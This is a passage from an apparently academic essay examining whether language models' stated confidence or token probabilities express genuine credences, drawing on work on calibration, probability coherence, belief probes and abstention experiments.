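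The third premise resembles the principle of charity but goes further. Philosophers such as Donald Davidson and David Lewis held that we can interpret someone as having beliefs only if we assume that many of those beliefs are true. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, adapt this principle to language models. They require a candidate for belief to be reasonably accurate on questions where we expect the model to know the answer. Two readings can both meet this standard, which doesn't require us to choose the more accurate one.

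Herrmann and Levinstein would also judge credences by a strictly proper scoring rule, not by calibration alone. In the 2023 data, stated confidence had the lower expected calibration error (ECE) on TriviaQA for all five models, but after temperature scaling the sampled probabilities had the better Brier score for four of them. Replacing "better calibrated" with "more accurate by the Brier score" in the third premise would therefore reverse the conclusion for those four models.

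### Imitating a calibrated speaker

Lin and colleagues, whom Keeling and Street quote, warned that a model could be calibrated "by simply imitating a calibrated individual". The confidence levels it states would then be copied from how someone else talks and would not be evidence of the model's own beliefs.

Simply imitating a person's stated confidence would rarely produce good calibration, however, because the model and the person make different mistakes. Suppose a careful quiz player says "90%" about capital cities and "60%" about rivers, and is right that often. A model that copies these figures but gets 70% of the capitals and 80% of the rivers right will be off by 20 points on both. To be calibrated, it needs information about its own accuracy.

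A calibrated model may have learned only how often it answers each type of question correctly. It might be unable to distinguish its right answers about rivers, for example, from its wrong ones. A researcher can test for this by measuring the AUROC of stated confidence within a single type of question. An AUROC above 0.5 means the model is using information beyond the question type.

Even a crude number could express a credence, though. A person who says "I'm usually right about rivers" is also relying on a track record, and may sincerely believe the answer to the degree stated. Imitation would be a serious objection if the number had no connection to anything else the model does, a possibility that calibration can't rule out.

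### Reports chosen for reward

Another objection is that the argument treats two outputs differently without good reason. If training for reward has turned answer-token probabilities into something other than beliefs, it should have done the same to stated confidence, which is also text the model learned to write for reward.

Wagner and Abend give the best reply. They describe a speaker who has beliefs, which may include a probability, and a goal that determines what the speaker says. In their coin example, a speaker who wants to guess correctly always says "heads", which hides the belief that heads has a 60% chance. But if someone asks how likely heads is, the accurate answer is "60%", so the same goal of accuracy leads the speaker to report the probability.

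They apply this to two models asked when Mark Bils was born. One gives a date, and the other gives the same date but adds that it isn't sure. If neither has a better candidate, both should always give that date, so a difference in confidence can show in their wording but not in how often they give the date.

The reply is that the reason for making a statement is separate from its content. A forecaster may choose her words for money, but "60% chance of rain" is still about rain. Likewise, a model's statement "I am 90% sure that Fincher directed it" is about who directed the film, whereas its probability of writing "Fincher" is about which word comes next. So a number may express a belief even if the model learned to write it for reward.

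Calibration doesn't show that the stated number expresses a credence. A recorded weather announcement can have the same content as the forecaster's statement, but the machine playing it believes nothing. Wagner and Abend's analysis assumes that the speaker's beliefs include a probability, which it aims to report accurately. They acknowledge that the probabilities models state are often poorly calibrated, but attribute this to limits in current models' knowledge and reasoning that further training can reduce. If training rewarded confident wording instead of accuracy, the number may only reflect which wording scored well.

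Training with a proper scoring rule removes that bad incentive, but it can't show whether the model had a credence to report. Herrmann and Levinstein note that economists elicit people's credences by paying them according to such a rule, which gives them a reason to state the credence they already have. A language model can't receive the payment, and it is unclear that it would care about money. In training, the rule changes the model's weights until its reports fit the results. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025), for example, rewards a model for calibrated confidence in an answer it has already given. This could produce calibrated numbers whether or not the model had a credence in the answer beforehand.

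Hofweber and colleagues point out that having 99% credence in something is different from believing that its chance is 99%. Someone who knows that a coin is fair is almost certain that the chance of heads is 0.5, but has a credence of only 0.5 in heads. In Wagner and Abend's account, the speaker reports a belief about a probability. That belief and the credence normally agree in a rational person, but in a model they could come from different internal states, so a sincere report of one might misstate the other.

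### What would count as a credence

Keeling and Street argue that each common way of measuring a model's confidence may fail to track its credences, if it has any. They object that stated confidence can change from one run to the next, so a single report can't simply be the credence. If a model wrote between 93% and 97% in nearly all of 100 runs, one could plausibly infer a credence of about 95%. But they add that nobody has explained how credences would reliably affect the distribution of a model's answers.

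Inferring credences from output probabilities requires a bridge principle, a rule linking probabilities of words to degrees of belief in propositions. Three such principles have been rejected. The first uses the probability of "Yes" alone, the second uses the total probability of all words for yes, and the third, a normalized principle, divides that total by the combined total for yes and no. Normalizing excludes the probability given to irrelevant words, but it still ignores words like "probably" and "unsure", which also express an attitude to the claim. All three principles also give different results when someone rewords the question, although the proposition stays the same.

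The randomness of stated confidence is the least troubling of these problems, since researchers can ask repeatedly or always take the most likely figure. The lack of a known mechanism matters more, though recent experiments have identified part of one. In Gemma 3 27B, changing the activations at the line break after an answer changed the confidence the model then stated. The stated confidence therefore depends on an earlier internal state, but this does not show that the state is a credence.

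Keeling and Street think the evidence that models have credences is inconclusive. Researchers can predict from a model's activations whether a statement is true, but the activations might encode something like desires whose strength happens to correlate with truth. This possibility is especially relevant after RLHF, because if people usually preferred true answers, a probe trained to separate right answers from wrong ones might detect expected reward instead of belief.

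Hofweber and colleagues offer the main alternative to treating stated confidence as the credence. They define a model's credence in a claim *p* by what they call the Minimal Assent Connection. One asks the model "Is it the case that *p*?" and calculates

cr(*p*) = as(*p*) / [ as(*p*) + ds(*p*) ]

where as(*p*) is the total probability of all replies that agree and ds(*p*) the total probability of all replies that disagree. Suppose, with invented figures, that agreeing replies have a probability of 0.60, disagreeing ones 0.20, and evasive or irrelevant ones 0.20. The model's credence is then 0.75. In practice, they suggest, the probabilities of "yes" and "no" alone may be close enough.

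This is the normalized principle that Keeling and Street reject. Hofweber and colleagues exclude replies such as "I am quite sure that *p*" from what determines a model's credence, because a model should say it is sure only if its credence is high. If such replies helped determine the credence, one could no longer cleanly ask whether the model's expressions of certainty fit what it believes. On this view, a stated confidence describes the credence and can be wrong about it.

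They also argue that a state is a belief only if its function is to be true, and that the function of a base model's internal states is to predict text. Tuning that rewards truthful answers can give those states the function of being true. So the training that made token probabilities overconfident may also have given the models beliefs. They acknowledge that human raters can reward only what the raters believe is true. Herrmann and Levinstein reject the argument about base models because a system can track the truth as a means to another goal. For example, people form true beliefs even though evolution selected them for reproductive success.

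The assent formula is close to P(True) and differs from the probability of producing an answer. This creates another problem for the original argument, which considers only two readings. In the multiple-choice tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, P(True) was better calibrated than the stated percentage in all six tuned models. The third premise would then imply that P(True) expresses those models' beliefs.

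After RLHF, the probability of "yes" depends on both the reference model's probability and the reward for saying yes. If tuning raised the assent share from 0.75 to 0.95 without giving the model any new information, the definition would still imply that the model believes the claim more strongly. Hofweber and colleagues connect the strength of a belief with how hard it is to give up in light of new evidence, which suggests a test. If the tuned model abandons the claim as easily as before, the definition has measured a stronger habit of saying yes. They also limit the definition to "revealed" belief, because it can't detect when a model answers contrary to its beliefs.

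Herrmann and Levinstein look for belief inside the network. They propose four requirements for an internal representation to count as belief-like, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy:* It is mostly right where we expect the model to know the answer.
- *Coherence:* It respects logic and probability, and doesn't change when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning.
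- *Uniformity:* Researchers can read it in the same way across subjects, such as cities and arithmetic.
- *Use:* The model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to determine its output.

Accuracy alone isn't enough because other properties, such as being easy to verify online, can coincide with truth in the test data. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier examined probes by Azaria and Mitchell that appeared to detect whether a model considered statements true. On a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once the set included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Other researchers found that truth corresponded to different directions in a model's activations for positive and negative sentences about cities, which is some evidence against uniformity.

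To test whether a model uses a representation, they suggest altering the representation and checking whether the model's behavior gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If researchers make its internal state represent "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, the model might recommend a newspaper instead.

By these standards, a stated confidence can at most report a credence, because the requirements apply to the underlying representation. Good calibration is mainly evidence about that representation's accuracy. It takes separate tests to establish that the representation is coherent and that the model uses it.

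### Whether the numbers are coherent

Probabilities have to obey rules that calibration doesn't test. If a model gives "it will rain tomorrow" 0.7 and "it won't rain tomorrow" 0.5, the model should be willing to pay 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 50 cents for one worth $1 if it doesn't. Together the tickets cost $1.20 and always pay $1, so buying both guarantees a loss. A set of bets like this is called a Dutch book.

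Hofweber and colleagues use an argument by the philosopher James Joyce to explain why anyone who aims at truth should avoid incoherence. In the rain example, the squared errors add up to 0.34 if it rains and 0.74 if it doesn't. Changing the credences to 0.6 and 0.4 lowers these totals to 0.32 and 0.72, so the coherent pair is more accurate whether or not it rains. Joyce proved that for every incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set that is more accurate whatever happens.

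*Rethinking LLM Confidence* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, ICML 2026) tested language models against such rules with a benchmark called CoherenceBench. The models had lower confidence on logically easier questions 31% of the time. This is incoherent. For example, "she was born in the 1950s" can't be less probable than "she was born in 1954", because the first is true whenever the second is.

Common methods for reducing calibration error left these violations unchanged. RLHF and step-by-step reasoning made the confidence estimates more useful but didn't make them coherent. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026), which reports the same main results, concludes that current confidence estimates "cannot be interpreted as coherent probabilities". The tests covered widely used confidence estimators in general, so this conclusion gives no reason to prefer token probabilities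 to stated confidence.

The ICML paper also reports training a model with a penalty whenever its confidences allowed a Dutch book. This improved coherence more than training with the Brier score, both on the kinds of questions used in training and on others. In theory, a model that perfectly minimized its expected Brier loss would report coherent probabilities. The result suggests that real training on right and wrong answers falls well short of that.

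Coherence is not sufficient for belief either. *JevBench* (Feng, 2026) tested 21 openly released models that return probabilities over fixed options by changing the question, for example by negating or rewording it, while keeping the case the same. The models' coherence scores ranged from 56.5 to 83.9, while a reference model that ignored the case and gave every option the same probability scored 89.4.

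*Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) measures coherence by the risk-free profit a trader could make from a model's stock market forecasts. Coherence varied more between models than accuracy did, so two models with similar accuracy can differ in how closely their forecasts follow the rules of probability.

Incoherence doesn't prove that a model lacks credences. People's probability judgments are incoherent too, and Hofweber and colleagues treat coherence as a standard that rational believers should meet, not as part of what a credence is. They add that a model might be incoherent because it learned from contradictory text. In a related experiment, some of the same researchers trained a model on partly artificial text whose coherence they controlled. The model's probabilities appeared to be more incoherent when the text was more incoherent.

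If rewording changes a model's stated confidence, that is a problem for the claim that stated confidence is itself the credence. A credence is an attitude to a proposition, so a model that states 90% for one wording and 60% for another with the same meaning would have two credences in one proposition. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that common confidence methods with good calibration or discrimination often fail tests of whether confidence depends on meaning rather than wording. Some give different confidence when only the wording of the prompt changes, and others barely respond when the meaning of the answer changes.

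Whether the numbers are poor evidence of one credence or there is no single credence depends on the kind of inconsistency. Random variation around a stable value would average out over many wordings. *Latent Coherence* (2026) separates such variation from persistent incoherence in seven frontier models. It uses the law of total probability:

P(*A*) = P(*A* | *B*) P(*B*) + P(*A* | not *B*) P(not *B*)

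Suppose a model gives *B* a probability of 0.5, and gives *A* a probability of 0.8 if *B* is true and 0.2 if *B* is false. To be coherent, it should then give *A* a probability of 0.5. If it says 0.7 on average over many wordings, the difference of 0.2 is persistent, meaning that averaging can't remove it. Large persistent differences tended to accompany inaccurate answers in every model. Longer reasoning was not associated with greater coherence.

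When a model rates competing answers separately, its confidences are often incoherent because they sum to more than 100%. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* attributes much of this overconfidence to suggestibility, a tendency to accept claims about which the model has little information. If so, a high number for an unfamiliar claim may reflect ignorance instead of strong belief. Dividing each confidence by the total across several alternatives partly corrects for this. On this account, the raw number would be evidence of a credence only when combined with the numbers for the alternatives.

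So the coherence tests are evidence against stated confidence being the model's credence. Stated confidence could still be fallible evidence of a single credence, but the more incoherence remains after averaging over wordings and correcting for suggestibility, the stronger the case that the model has no single credence.

### Whether confidence guides action

Credences are supposed to help explain what an agent does. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether confidence helps explain what language models do by letting them decline to answer. They used 1,000 four-option factual questions and analyzed GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model.

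In the first phase, each model had to choose one of the four options. The researchers recorded the probability of its choice and corrected it by temperature scaling on separate questions. In another run, they showed the model its answer and asked it to pick one of ten confidence levels. In the second phase, they repeated the questions with a fifth option, not answering, and told the models to choose it if they saw no clearly correct answer. They then modeled the chance that a model would abstain as

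P(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β_C × confidence + β_D × difficulty)

where σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1 and the β coefficients are fitted to the data. Leaving out difficulty, suppose β₀ is 4 and β_C is −10. The model would be equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of 0.4. It would abstain 73% of the time at a confidence of 0.3 and 12% of the time at 0.6.

The models behaved as if they applied such a threshold. Confidence affected whether they abstained about ten times as much as the other factors the researchers considered, including how easily a search could find relevant information and what the question was about. When the researchers later told the models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a given level, the models adjusted how often they abstained.

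Stated confidence helped predict abstention in all four models even after accounting for token probability, although it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The third premise uses a reading's fit with correctness to decide whether it expresses belief, but here stated confidence fit correctness less well and still added information about what the model would do. The result supports treating stated confidence as evidence of an internal state that guides action, and token probability as evidence of one too, since it also predicted abstention.

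To test whether confidence affects abstention, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma's activations. The model abstained less when they steered it toward higher confidence and more when they steered it toward lower confidence. This evidence is weaker than it seems because they found the steering direction by comparing cases in which the model put much more probability on its best answer than on abstaining with cases in which the difference was small. Steering in that direction could therefore reduce abstention directly, whether or not it changed the model's confidence in its answer. In a further analysis, they attributed most of the effect to probability moving from the abstention option to the real answers, but that is nearly the same as abstaining less. A direction computed from the first phase, where abstaining was not an option, would give a cleaner test.

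A model's behavior also depends on how reluctant it is to give a wrong answer. The researchers excluded Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained on only 4% of the questions. It may have been very confident, or its training may have made it prefer answering. Credences explain behavior only together with what an agent wants, so we can't infer a high credence from a low abstention rate alone.

Bets would help to show whether a calibrated report expresses a credence if models cared about winning them. Current Dutch-book tests calculate which bets a model's numbers would justify, but don't observe the model betting. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Evaluating Large Language Model Confidence* takes a similar approach to abstention. It scores a model's confidence by how well someone would do if they answered only when that confidence exceeded a threshold, averaged over many thresholds. For example, if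 a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4 and abstaining earns nothing, it is worth answering only when the chance of being right is above 0.8. Someone who relied on a stated 90% when the true chance was 60% would lose 1 point on average. The score measures how well the model's confidence guides decisions, but not whether the model uses that confidence to make its own decisions.

Seeing whether a language model changes its answer is a more natural test, because it doesn't require the model to want money. A researcher could select answers with equal token probabilities but different stated confidences, and present the same counterevidence against each. If the model kept the answers with higher stated confidence more often, its stated confidence would contain information about the strength of its beliefs that the token probabilities lack. Hofweber and colleagues doubt that rational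 rules for updating apply to current models, since it is unclear what counts as evidence for them. But Herrmann and Levinstein note that models use new information within a conversation, which is enough for this experiment.

Kumaran and colleagues could also predict confidence from Gemma's activations just before it answered. They conclude that token probability and stated confidence each leave out part of a richer, multidimensional internal representation. This fits the view that stated confidence is fallible evidence of a credence better than the view that it is the credence. It is also compatible with the model having no single credence, because a representation with several dimensions may not reduce to one degree of belief. Researchers could test this by looking for a single internal quantity that predicts when a model abstains, which answers it gives up and what confidence it states.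 If each depended on a different quantity, no one number would be the model's credence in its answer.
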